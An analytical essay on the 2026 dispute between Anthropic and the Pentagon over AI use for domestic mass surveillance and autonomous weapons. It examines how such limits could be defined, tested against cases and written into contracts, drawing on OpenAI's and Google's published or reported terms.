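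Reliability matters much less to the surveillance exception, since a model that never made mistakes would give the government more power over Americans than an error-prone one. Amodei was concerned that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. When Congress and the courts left agencies free to buy such records, most people were still protected because reading them took so much work. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported Anthropic with a brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and on the dangers of applying AI to it.

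Michael's own account suggests that the Pentagon and Anthropic did disagree about lawful work. According to The New American, he said on a podcast that Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its AI to collect public information about people in bulk.

Defenders of the lawful-use standard can reply that Congress knows about the purchases and has not banned them, so a company that refuses to help is overruling what is in effect a decision by Congress. That reply gives too much weight to inaction. Bills fail for many reasons, and the one the House passed in 2024 concerned buying data rather than having a model read all of it. But if Congress examined bulk analysis by AI and expressly allowed it, a developer could no longer call the law outdated and would have to say that it thinks the law is wrong.

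Companies might also call any law they dislike outdated. A developer can guard against this by naming the practical obstacle that used to limit the government and showing that its product removes that obstacle. Anthropic can do this for surveillance, where the obstacle was the number of people needed to read the records. It would be harder to do for analysing satellite photographs of a foreign airfield, because intelligence agencies have done that for decades.

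The surveillance exception protects only Americans, and Amodei expressly supports lawful foreign intelligence. People elsewhere might reasonably ask why their privacy counts for less. One answer is that domestic surveillance poses a particular threat to democracy because officials can use it against opponents, journalists and voters who might remove them. Spying on people abroad is less useful for staying in power, and countries do it partly to prevent attacks.

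This answer works if the aim is to protect American democracy, as Amodei usually puts it, but not if the aim is to protect privacy as a human right. The Catholic scholars base their objection to mass surveillance on the dignity of the person, which does not depend on US citizenship. A developer that adopted their reasoning would also have to refuse much foreign intelligence work, including some that Anthropic already supports.

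### Declining to take part

Companies sometimes refuse to supply a government for a legal purpose. In 2016 the drug maker Pfizer tightened its distribution rules to keep its products out of executions by lethal injection. More than 20 other drug companies already had similar rules. Pfizer did not want its medicines used to kill people, and it could refuse on that ground without showing that the drugs were unreliable or that the law was out of date.

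A company's own values are a hard reason to refute, but they justify less than the other reasons for refusing do. They explain why Anthropic will not help with a use, but give no reason why OpenAI or Google should refuse too. They also depend on who runs the company. A handful of executives choose the values, and their choice affects thousands of employees and millions of customers. The next chief executive may have different values, or may share them but be less able to afford refusing.

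Anyone who defends Anthropic on this ground must also accept refusals they dislike. Another supplier might sincerely object to helping a particular ally, or to any work on arms control. The Pentagon can accommodate such objections if companies state them before it signs a contract, apply them consistently and keep them few. It could not plan operations with a supplier that raised a new objection during each one. Amodei claimed that Anthropic met this standard, writing that it had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the military's use of Claude "in an ad hoc manner".

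### Whether a refusal is a veto

Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations is the most serious objection to all four reasons. If the charge were accurate, even a well-founded red line would give a private company power that belongs to elected officials.

A veto, in the ordinary sense, stops somebody else's decision. Anthropic's restrictions were terms that the government could accept or reject, and the Pentagon worked under them for months before asking for new ones. Anthropic had no technical means of stopping an operation, and officials who found the restrictions unacceptable could buy from someone else. They did so, and by September the Pentagon's technology chief put the share of classified AI work that had left Anthropic at 90% (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

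Elected officials were also divided, and Hegseth spoke only for the executive branch. A March letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026) called the concerns behind Anthropic's two limits "not unreasonable" and criticised the Pentagon for neglecting legal oversight and testing. The letter has no legal force.

The objection still has some merit while the military has no other capable supplier, because a refusal then works much like a veto. Amodei partly addressed this concern by promising to keep Claude available, on the terms Anthropic had proposed, for as long as the handover required. That would have kept most work going, but it would not have helped with the two uses Anthropic refused.

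Nearly all suppliers refused to sell drugs for executions. In a 2015 hearing, Justice Samuel Alito called the campaign to cut off the supply a "guerrilla war against the death penalty". Some states postponed executions, but others bought drugs from small pharmacies that mix their own, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas. Together, the refusals made a lawful policy slower and more expensive to carry out but did not end it. A military with a large budget and its own engineers could probably work around refusals by AI developers too, though perhaps with a worse model.

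### Soldiers who can refuse

Governments have always needed many people's cooperation to use force, and those people sometimes refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Amodei touches on this in his February statement, which says that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day.

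Developers have a reason to refuse some lawful uses even where the law is clear, because a legal ban works only if someone in the chain of command acts on it. Firing on peaceful protesters is already illegal, and American service members must disobey a plainly unlawful order. But if a president could send a thousand armed drones with the help of a few loyal technicians, far fewer people would be in a position to uphold the law. Likewise, an agency that needs thousands of analysts for surveillance runs a greater risk that one of them will object or talk to a journalist than an agency that needs only a few.

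The argument that soldiers can act as a check by refusing orders also supports a different limit from the one Anthropic asked for. Requiring a human decision on each attack does not help much if one obedient officer can approve hundreds of attacks an hour. A limit that preserved this check would cap the number of weapons or attacks one person may control, or require approval from people in separate units. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) likewise treats a human in the "kill chain", the series of decisions that leads to a lethal strike, as only a partial answer.

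Soldiers are far from a perfect check. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and most of those present took part or did nothing. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and some of the surviving villagers and got those villagers out. A machine would not have killed out of anger or fear, as some of the soldiers may have done, but it also would not have acted as Thompson did unless someone had designed it to refuse.

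Developers could try to build that refusal into a model. Current models do refuse some military requests, but not for reasons a conscientious soldier would recognise. Li and colleagues found that the three leading commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as bad. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and gave lawful advice less often when it did answer.

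Even if refusals became more sensible, whoever trains the model would decide what it refuses, and a government planning to abuse its power could demand a version that always obeys. The Pentagon has also complained that built-in restrictions make Claude hard to depend on, and the appeals court gave that complaint weight. The same complaint would apply to a model that refused sensibly.

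## Defining the line so that it can be applied

A developer that refuses only illegal uses can rely on the law's definitions, but one that also refuses some lawful uses has to write its own, because legal terms mark where conduct becomes unlawful and the developer wants to stop earlier. Wittes (2026) argues in *Thinking About Anthropic's Red Lines* that Anthropic's policy must restrict some legal mass surveillance, since barring Claude only from unlawful surveillance would repeat what the Pentagon had already offered. Apart from the example of purchased records, Anthropic had not explained publicly which legal surveillance its policy restricted.

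Wittes, who edits Lawfare, supports Anthropic's lawsuit and thinks a company may decide which uses it sells its product for. But he complains that Anthropic would have to explain its two limits to a court much more exactly than it had in public.

The law can still supply parts of a definition. Anthropic usually says "Americans", which leaves it unclear whether a Canadian with a green card is included. Intelligence law uses the term "US person", which includes citizens, permanent residents and many American companies and associations. A developer could adopt that term and still refuse things the law allows.

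Anthropic has also described its weapons limit in at least four ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic's complaint, which Wittes quotes, added the words "without human oversight". Amodei's February statement was about weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, and in June he described a principle that a human makes the final decision. The choice of wording can change which weapons are banned. For example, if a ship's gun fires by itself while a sailor stands ready to switch it off, there is human oversight, but no human makes the final decision to fire.

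### Eight test cases

A drafter can test a wording by applying it to concrete cases and asking which fact settles each one. If two careful readers know all the facts and still disagree, the wording is unclear. The table applies this test to Anthropic's two limits, based on the company's public statements and the exceptions it says it offered.

| Case | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's defensive system shoots down incoming missiles automatically | Not covered | Anthropic's exception for missile defense; without it, unclear |
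| An officer approves a drone swarm's attack on a group of vehicles, and the drones divide the targets among themselves | Unclear | Whether approving the group counts as deciding on each attack |
| Software finds each target and a person confirms it within seconds | Not covered | A person makes the final decision, however quickly |
| Software ranks targets for officers to approve | Not covered | Officers make the final decision |
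| Cameras at a military base compare every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists | Unclear | Whether guarding a site counts as mass surveillance |
| An agency buys location records on millions of Americans and has a model build profiles from them | Covered | Amodei named this kind of use |
| A model follows the spread of a disease through health records | Unclear | Whether the purpose matters |
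| A model analyses data on Americans that someone else collected | Unclear | Whether the limit applies to analysis, and of data from which sources |

None of the four weapons cases clearly falls under the ban. The ban would cover a drone that loses its radio link and then chooses which tanks to attack, but Wittes suspects that it covers nothing the military now does. He writes that American forces do not use fully autonomous weapons without humans in the loop, and that such weapons might not pass a legal review.

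Wittes is probably right about current practice, but a legal review is a weaker barrier than he implies, since a weapon meant for the open ocean could pass one. A ban on something nobody does yet can still be useful. Emil Michael told Pirate Wires that the planned Golden Dome missile shield would have to work automatically, and the Pentagon is open about its interest in autonomous weapons. But neither side has ever applied the ban, so nobody has had to work out where it begins.

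### Missile defense and drone swarms

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesman said every draft the company proposed would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses". A Pentagon official replied, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The words "similar uses" leave room for argument. For example, a system that shoots down a missile might also be able to destroy the launcher before it fires again, but that could kill the launcher's crew.

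Michael rejected any line based on a weapon's purpose. In an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon's world has "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. He has a point, because the same missile can protect a ship or start an attack. A drafter could avoid the problem by specifying what the weapon may hit, for example only munitions and uncrewed aircraft in flight. That would allow missile defense and defending a base against drones while its personnel sleep, but not an automatic attack on the launcher's crew.

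Even this exception would carry some risk to people. Wittes notes that falling debris from intercepted weapons regularly kills people. The software could also mistake an aircraft for a missile. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as an incoming missile.

How the line applies to a swarm depends on what a person must approve. Suppose an officer approves an attack by 50 drones on a column of vehicles, and the drones decide among themselves which vehicle each one hits. Because the officer approved the attack, the swarm does not take humans out of the loop "entirely". But nobody decided to attack any particular vehicle, and one of them may turn out to be an ambulance. The wording should specify whether a person must approve each target or may approve a group, and over what area and for how long a group approval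 applies.

With a swarm, it is also unclear how close a model must be to the weapon before the limit applies. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, discusses a Pentagon drone swarm trial that used OpenAI's open models. Shoker writes that one could read the company's policy as allowing or forbidding a tool that turns spoken orders into digital ones, depending on whether the tool helps build a weapon or is separate from it. Anthropic's objection to Claude "powering" an autonomous weapon leaves the same question open. A drafter could answer it by listing the functions the model may not perform, such as identifying a target, choosing among targets or giving the order to fire.

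### The 99% autonomous weapon

Critics argue that bans on full autonomy are too easy to evade. A system could search an area, identify and track a vehicle, choose a missile and put a red box on a screen, leaving a person five seconds to press a button. The software would have done almost all of the work, but the system would not be fully autonomous, so Anthropic's limit would not apply. If the person always pressed the button, the result would be almost the same as if there were no person.

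Having a person press a button is not enough to ensure human control, but the share of work done by software is a poor measure of that control. A judge may spend ten minutes on a warrant application that took the police three months to prepare, and that review is a meaningful check if the judge reads the application and sometimes refuses. For a human decision on a target to be a meaningful check, the person likewise needs enough time, some information besides the software's conclusion, and real freedom to refuse.

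These conditions can be hard to meet when there are many targets. A US official cited in the interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Bloomberg Originals, June 2026) put the military's capacity with language models at 5,000 targets a day. If one person spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 830 hours, a day's work for just over 100 people. At ten seconds each, two people could do them all, and this would still satisfy a rule that a human makes the final decision.

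A better wording would set minimum conditions for the decision, such as at least five minutes per target, access to the original images and a cap on how many attacks one person may approve in an hour. Five minutes is far too long when shells are already falling on a position and may be too short for a strike on an apartment building, so the drafter could set one minimum for planned strikes and a shorter one for targets that are firing at the time.

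Another approach would define a real decision by how well people make it. Some airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether staff notice them. A military could likewise plant known mistakes among the proposed targets. If reviewers approve most of the planted mistakes, their approval is a formality, and the contract could treat the system as fully autonomous. This test would also allow quick approvals where people can make them well.

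### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign in Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a New York Times report that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault. Outdated targeting data may have been the cause, since the school stood on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy.

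American forces were using Claude at the time. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. It ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which proposes targets, ranks them by importance and helps match weapons to them. It is unknown whether Claude had any part in choosing the school. The journalist Karen Hao said on Science Friday that US officials had called it unlikely that AI was to blame.

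Emily Chang asked Amodei about the strike on Bloomberg's *The Circuit*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), he called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that using them in the strike would not have violated the company's policies. Anthropic had established the principle that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had obeyed it.

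The Next Web finds the two answers hard to reconcile, because someone who does not know how the military used a model cannot know that it obeyed the principle. Amodei may have been reasoning from how Maven normally works, with officers approving the targets. That is a fair basis for his "I think", but it is not evidence about this strike.

Anthropic's limit on full autonomy concerns who makes the decision, so it does not apply when an officer approves a terrible mistake. But one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limit was that Claude is not reliable enough to choose targets, and that reason also applies when a person makes the final decision. If a model mistakes a school for a naval building because its data are old, an officer with ten seconds to decide will probably approve the target. A developer worried about reliability should therefore also set conditions for decision support, such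 as a check on the age of the data.

Refusing decision support altogether would be a far larger step, and it would not prevent such errors. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers using outdated maps identified the wrong building. A model that compared several sources might have caught that mistake. By April 6, American forces had reportedly struck 13,000 targets in Iran, or about 340 a day. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI targeting effort, asked about such numbers, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

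### Wittes's repairs to the surveillance limit

Wittes considers the surveillance limit the bigger problem because it would probably block work the Pentagon already wants to do. No legal category narrows the phrase "mass surveillance", so read literally it includes cameras at a base, studies of COVID vaccination, and mapping where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing, which would help protect them.

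Wittes first considers tying the limit to statutes, so that Claude could work on surveillance that Congress has authorised, such as the Section 702 programme, but not on collection under Executive Order 12333 alone. He rejects the idea because FISA deals mainly with communications and leaves out bank transactions, satellite images, medical records and DNA. Another objection has arisen since March, because Section 702 expired in June and a limit tied to it would now depend on certifications that run out next year.

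He then proposes three changes:

- The limit should apply to acquiring data, for example by hacking, and not to analysing it.
- It should apply only to covert surveillance. Collection that the government openly acknowledges would normally fall outside, provided its purpose is not intelligence, law enforcement or defense.
- It should apply to every kind of data, and not only to communications.

Together, these changes would bar Claude from covertly gathering bulk data on large numbers of Americans for intelligence purposes without a warrant or other legal process. The third strengthens the limit. The second sensibly allows disease tracking but works less well for cameras at a base, which are in plain view but do not get the benefit of Wittes's presumption because they serve a defense purpose.

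### Whether to exclude analysis

Amodei described the first change in a memo to employees, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. He said that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He wrote that this was the one line in the contract that exactly matched the scenario Anthropic was most worried about.

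The memo is one side's account, and Michael has called both of Anthropic's concerns "red herrings". But other reports are consistent with it. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* cites anonymous sources who said the Pentagon wanted to analyse Americans' locations, browsing histories and card payments. The Spokesman-Review, citing The New York Times, reported that Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but balked at the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans.

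Buying data is a business transaction that needs no AI. A data broker delivers a file of location records, and only then does an analyst use the model to find out which phones were near a protest and where their owners sleep. Wittes's wording might bar Claude from helping to arrange a secret purchase but allow it to build a profile of everyone in the file.

Wittes argues that Anthropic should keep Claude away from spying but not regulate how the government handles data it has lawfully acquired. He is right that a ban on all analysis would be unworkable, because it would also prohibit the disease studies and the map of American homes. A limit on collection is also easier to apply, because an agency usually knows when it obtained a file. AI models are making even that less certain. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) examines how intelligence rules built around databases apply to these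 models, which do not work like databases. If an agency buys a model that learned from Americans' private records, it is debatable whether the agency has collected those records.

A developer could instead define the limit by what the model produces. For example, it could forbid using the model to draw conclusions about identifiable US persons from bulk data unless the agency already has a specific reason to examine each person. "Identifiable" would have to include someone whose name isn't in the data but whose phone spends every night at the same address.

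| Case | Wittes's wording | Limit on what the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras at a base | Probably not covered | Not covered if the model only looks for known suspects; covered if it builds a history of every visitor |
| Bought location data | Purchase possibly covered; analysis not covered | Covered for profiles of individuals; not covered for traffic counts |
| Disease tracking | Not covered if done openly for public health | Not covered for totals; covered for tracing named people, unless the contract makes an exception |
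| Data someone else collected | Not covered | Same result as if the agency had collected it |

The second approach fits Anthropic's stated concern better and allows work the Pentagon says it needs. Pirate Wires reports that the department uses commercial data to adjust its AI systems and to understand how people generally behave, neither of which requires conclusions about a particular person. But the approach would also block some legitimate work, such as the search for an unknown spy, where officers may have no specific reason to suspect anyone until they have searched everyone's records. It would also be stricter than Anthropic's reported position, because it would stop a model from reading stored FISA material to find suspicious Americans.

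A single adjective, like "private", can determine whether such a limit covers purchased records. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), OpenAI's contract originally protected only "private information", which would have left out data bought from brokers.

### Vague terms in the law

Defenders of the lawful-use standard can fairly call Anthropic's terms vague, but the government's terms are not much clearer on the same cases. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. Automatic missile defense on a ship easily meets that requirement, but it is unclear whether a swarm whose targets scatter does. The directive sets no minimum time for a person to confirm a target, and it does not apply to separate software that ranks targets. For surveillance, the "lawful" standard is clear enough to decide the case of the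 base cameras, but no court has settled whether an agency may buy location records that it would need a warrant to demand.

Shoker overstates American policy when she writes that Anthropic was only asking for what it already requires. The directive allows senior officials to approve weapons that attack without a human decision. She is more convincing when she suggests that the two sides may have disagreed about what appropriate judgment means in practice. Militaries have not agreed on what counts as adequate human supervision, and she notes that governments have interpreted legal terms loosely before. The Obama administration, for example, left certain civilians out of its counts of people killed by drones.

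The law's main advantage is that it has people and procedures for settling doubtful cases. A commander can ask a military lawyer what "feasible" precautions are, and the lawyer can consult manuals and earlier decisions. Nobody outside Anthropic has comparable material for interpreting "mass surveillance". Shoker thinks AI companies keep their policies vague to preserve "optionality". Vagueness also suits a customer that expects to be the one interpreting the contract.

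A developer that wants others to apply its limit could publish the rule with examples of cases it has already decided, as tax authorities do. It would state that missile defense is allowed and profiling from purchased data is not, and explain why. This would partly answer Michael's objection that he could not foresee every exception, because an officer facing a new case could compare it with the nearest example. Published examples would also have exposed disagreements earlier. Amodei told Michael in an email of February 15, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". He sent it 12 days before the deadline that Hegseth later set.

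## Writing the limit into a contract

A definition limits the Pentagon only once it is in a signed contract, and other wording in the contract can weaken it. OpenAI's agreement is the best public example. The company published two paragraphs of it on February 28, 2026, and two further provisions on March 2, but most of the rest is secret. In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents from a freedom of information lawsuit. They include a February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight", so a hidden clause could change how the published ones work.

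### The opening grant

The published text begins, "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". Its use must also be consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that these qualifications add almost nothing. It says that "applicable law" repeats "lawful", that operational requirements are whatever the Pentagon's operations need, and that the military could write the protocols itself because no established ones exist yet. This is probably too dismissive of the protocols, since the Pentagon already has rules for testing weapons and OpenAI could argue that its own technical safeguards count as well. But the published text doesn't name any protocol, so OpenAI would have to establish that its safeguards qualify.

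Taken alone, the grant gives the Pentagon everything the law allows, so any further limit has to come from a later clause. Astral Codex Ten objects that later clauses do not automatically override the grant. But courts usually give a specific term more weight than a general one, so a flat ban on a named use would probably survive next to a broad grant. A careful drafter would still write "except as stated below" into the grant. OpenAI's bigger problem is that most of its specific clauses also depend on what the law requires.

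### Autonomous weapons and the dated directive

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Few weapons meet that condition, because Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgment and lets senior officials approve weapons that attack without a human decision. Nuclear weapons are a likely exception, since the Pentagon promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use them.

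The one thing the clause adds to the law is a promise to OpenAI to comply with Pentagon policy, which a bare lawful-use standard might not include. But Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, points out that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. OpenAI's public red line is unconditional: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." A drafter could have put that limit into the contract by ending the clause's sentence after "autonomous weapons".

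The same condition applies to "other high-stakes decisions". The model may not make a decision that existing rules reserve for a person, such as the approval three senior officials must give before certain autonomous weapons enter development. OpenAI gives a "social credit" system as an example of a decision it would refuse to automate. The clause would cover such a system only if some rule already required a human to approve the scores.

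The next sentence cites the directive by date ("dtd 25 January 2023") and says that any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this sentence as describing the directive without creating a duty under the contract. Tillipman, writing in Washington Technology, thinks the date suggests that the parties meant that version of the directive, but does not consider it conclusive without the rest of the contract.

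A court could well treat the sentence as a promise, because "must undergo" would be an odd way to write a mere description. That matters more because President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June. If a new version shortened the tests, the Pentagon might still have to meet the 2023 standard under its contract with OpenAI. But the sentence only covers testing, so the Pentagon could drop the senior officials' approval or the requirement to design weapons for human judgment without breaking it.

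### Surveillance and purchased data

The original surveillance clause restates existing law. It requires any handling of "private information" in intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other rules that already bind the Pentagon. A separate sentence excludes domestic police work unless the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it.

The clause also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The final phrase is hard to parse, but it seems to allow any monitoring that follows the existing rules. The word "unconstrained" also weakens the limit. Even the NSA's bulk collection of phone records eventually had court-approved rules on who could search them, so officials could have called it constrained.

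Before the March additions, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak said on X that the agreement did not permit the collection or analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. He added that the Pentagon shared this interpretation, according to *Two quotes from the OpenAI DoW AMA*. The published text covered only "private information", as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, and did not mention data bought in bulk, so the negotiators' understanding would be poor protection if their successors had only the text.

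The gap closed partly because of public pressure. According to Tillipman, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott had helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. On March 2, OpenAI announced a provision that, "consistent with applicable laws", bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. Under a second provision, the Pentagon understands this ban to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

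This restriction probably goes beyond the law, which mostly lets the Pentagon buy and analyse such data. Tillipman is less sure, because "consistent with applicable laws" may let the Pentagon decide what the restriction covers. But if it covered only illegal surveillance, the reference to purchased data would have almost no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make a term pointless.

The new wording leaves out "mass", so read literally it would stop an officer from using ChatGPT to monitor one suspected spy, even with a court order. The Pentagon probably did not intend that, and could argue that the opening words still allow all lawful surveillance. A drafter could avoid the conflict by deleting the opening words and adding an exception for surveillance under an individual court order.

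The word "intentionally" creates another loophole. Suppose an analyst gives the model a purchased file with the movements of two million phones and asks which owners behave like foreign agents. To answer, the model has to track every phone. The analyst could say that the purpose was to find foreign agents and any tracking of Americans was incidental.

There is good reason to include such a word, since an officer who asks for a summary of a foreign report should not breach the contract if an American's name appears in it. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include incidental results that the user could foresee, or requiring a set procedure when incidental results appear. Either would cover the phone file without penalising the officer.

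OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. If that commitment is binding, it adds a great deal to existing law, which does not stop the NSA from buying ChatGPT. But the provisions published on March 2 do not include it, and The Intercept (2026) reported that month that it was unclear whether the contract did. OpenAI's announcement says that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to arrange. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place. The exclusion also applies to agencies rather than to all intelligence work, so intelligence officers on a regional command's staff could presumably still use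 the system.

### Law at signing and law as it changes

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must follow the current standards even if the government later changes them. When a user on X asked which provision did this, Mulligan quoted the published weapons paragraph and said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

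Critics instead read "lawful purposes" in the opening grant to mean whatever is lawful when the Pentagon uses the system. Howard and Versweyveld note that parties who want to fix the law as it stands at signing can use a freezing clause. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and the experts the two consulted could not recall seeing one in American government procurement. The published text doesn't contain one. This is a strong argument about the wording. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who gave feedback on their draft, shares their view that the published language adds little to "all lawful use".

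Their argument from Supreme Court precedent is weaker. In 1871 a railroad settled an injury claim by giving a couple named Mottley free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court refused to enforce the settlement because the law now prohibited what the railroad had promised. OpenAI worries instead that the government will loosen a rule, which would not make it illegal to keep the old promise. If the Pentagon stopped requiring realistic tests of autonomous weapons, it could still lawfully carry them out. A customer can promise to do less than the law permits without taking power away from Congress.

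The government has also had to pay for breaking promises of this sort. In 1981, two companies paid it $156 million for leases that gave them the right to look for oil off North Carolina, subject to certain permits. In 1990, Congress passed a law that delayed approval by at least 13 months. The government argued that the leases allowed the delay, but in *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the government had broken its promise and must return the money.

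The case depended on the wording of the leases, which named particular statutes under which future regulations would apply and then referred to "all other applicable" regulations. Because the parties had specified which future rules they accepted, the Court concluded that the catch-all phrase covered only existing rules. According to ELR's *Marathon Oil Co. v. United States* (1998), the appeals court had ruled for the government on other grounds but also read the phrase as excluding later legislation.

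*Mobil Oil* therefore shows that "applicable" can mean "applicable at signing", but it doesn't help OpenAI much, because OpenAI's published text has no list of future rules to contrast with existing ones. The text cites a dated directive in one sentence and refers to law and policy without dates in others. By the Court's style of reasoning, the parties knew how to specify a version when they wanted to, so the undated references probably include later changes.

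The remedy for breaching even an explicit freezing clause might be only money. Congress could still change the law, and under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is often not liable when a general public law disrupts its own contracts. That defence applies less obviously when the Pentagon rewrites its own directive than when Congress passes a law, but it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

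A drafter can avoid much of this by copying the desired standard into the contract as an ordinary promise. For example, an annex could reproduce the testing rules from the 2023 directive, and the contract could require the Pentagon to follow both the annex and current law. Requiring both matters because laws can also become stricter. Section 702 was in force when OpenAI signed but expired in June, so a contract that measured lawfulness only by the law at signing could treat searches as permitted after their legal basis had ended. With an annex, though, officers would have to follow old rules for one supplier's model, and Emil Michael wanted to remove that kind of difference between suppliers.

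### Who decides whether a use is lawful

OpenAI's published clauses do not name anyone to settle disagreements about what is lawful. Tillipman writes that, in practice, the government is the first and often the only interpreter when the AI is used. Altman seems to accept this. He told OpenAI's employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce its two limits, which would have given it more say over what they meant.

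A contract could put the decision somewhere between the two. It might require the Pentagon's general counsel to write an opinion before the military uses the AI in a new way, and to show it to a security-cleared lawyer at the supplier. It might send disputes to a cleared arbitrator. To meet Michael's objection about missiles that arrive in 90 seconds, the contract could let urgent operations go ahead and have the arbitrator review them within a few days. The Pentagon would still be giving an outsider some influence over its legal judgments, which Hegseth's January memorandum suggests it would resist.

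### What a supplier can do about a breach

Restating the law in a contract can still be worthwhile because it gives the supplier its own claim. If the government unlawfully searched someone else's records, OpenAI generally could not sue. But if the contract repeats the prohibition, the same search also breaches a promise to OpenAI.

OpenAI's options for pursuing that claim depend on the type of contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards under the Contract Disputes Act. The government can also order changes to the work or end the contract for its own convenience. The Act does not apply to "other transaction" agreements such as OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. If the classified deployment is an amendment to that agreement, as the documents suggest, OpenAI has only the dispute procedures and remedies it negotiated,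 which are not public.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated its terms. But termination comes too late to stop the violation, and it ends the model's use in thousands of harmless tasks as well as the disputed one. The government might also keep using the model anyway. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep using it until a replacement was ready.

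A supplier could more easily exercise a right to suspend only the disputed use, because it would not have to give up the whole contract to enforce one clause. The Pentagon would see even a partial suspension as a threat to operations, so the contract would have to give it notice and time to respond. Compensation is a poor alternative, because the people under surveillance suffer most of the harm and OpenAI would struggle to prove a financial loss.

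All these remedies depend on the developer having a contract with the Pentagon. When a model reaches the military inside another company's product, as Claude did through Palantir, some of the terms may be in a private agreement between the two companies. The developer then needs the intermediary to promise to pass the limit on to its customer and enforce it.

### The terms other suppliers accepted

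Google reached its agreement for classified work in late April 2026. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked.

Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites an anonymous source who said the parties agreed that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The same source said that Google has no veto. It would worry a drafter that "should not" is weaker than "will not", and that "appropriate" is as vague here as it is in Directive 3000.09. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal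 restrictions".

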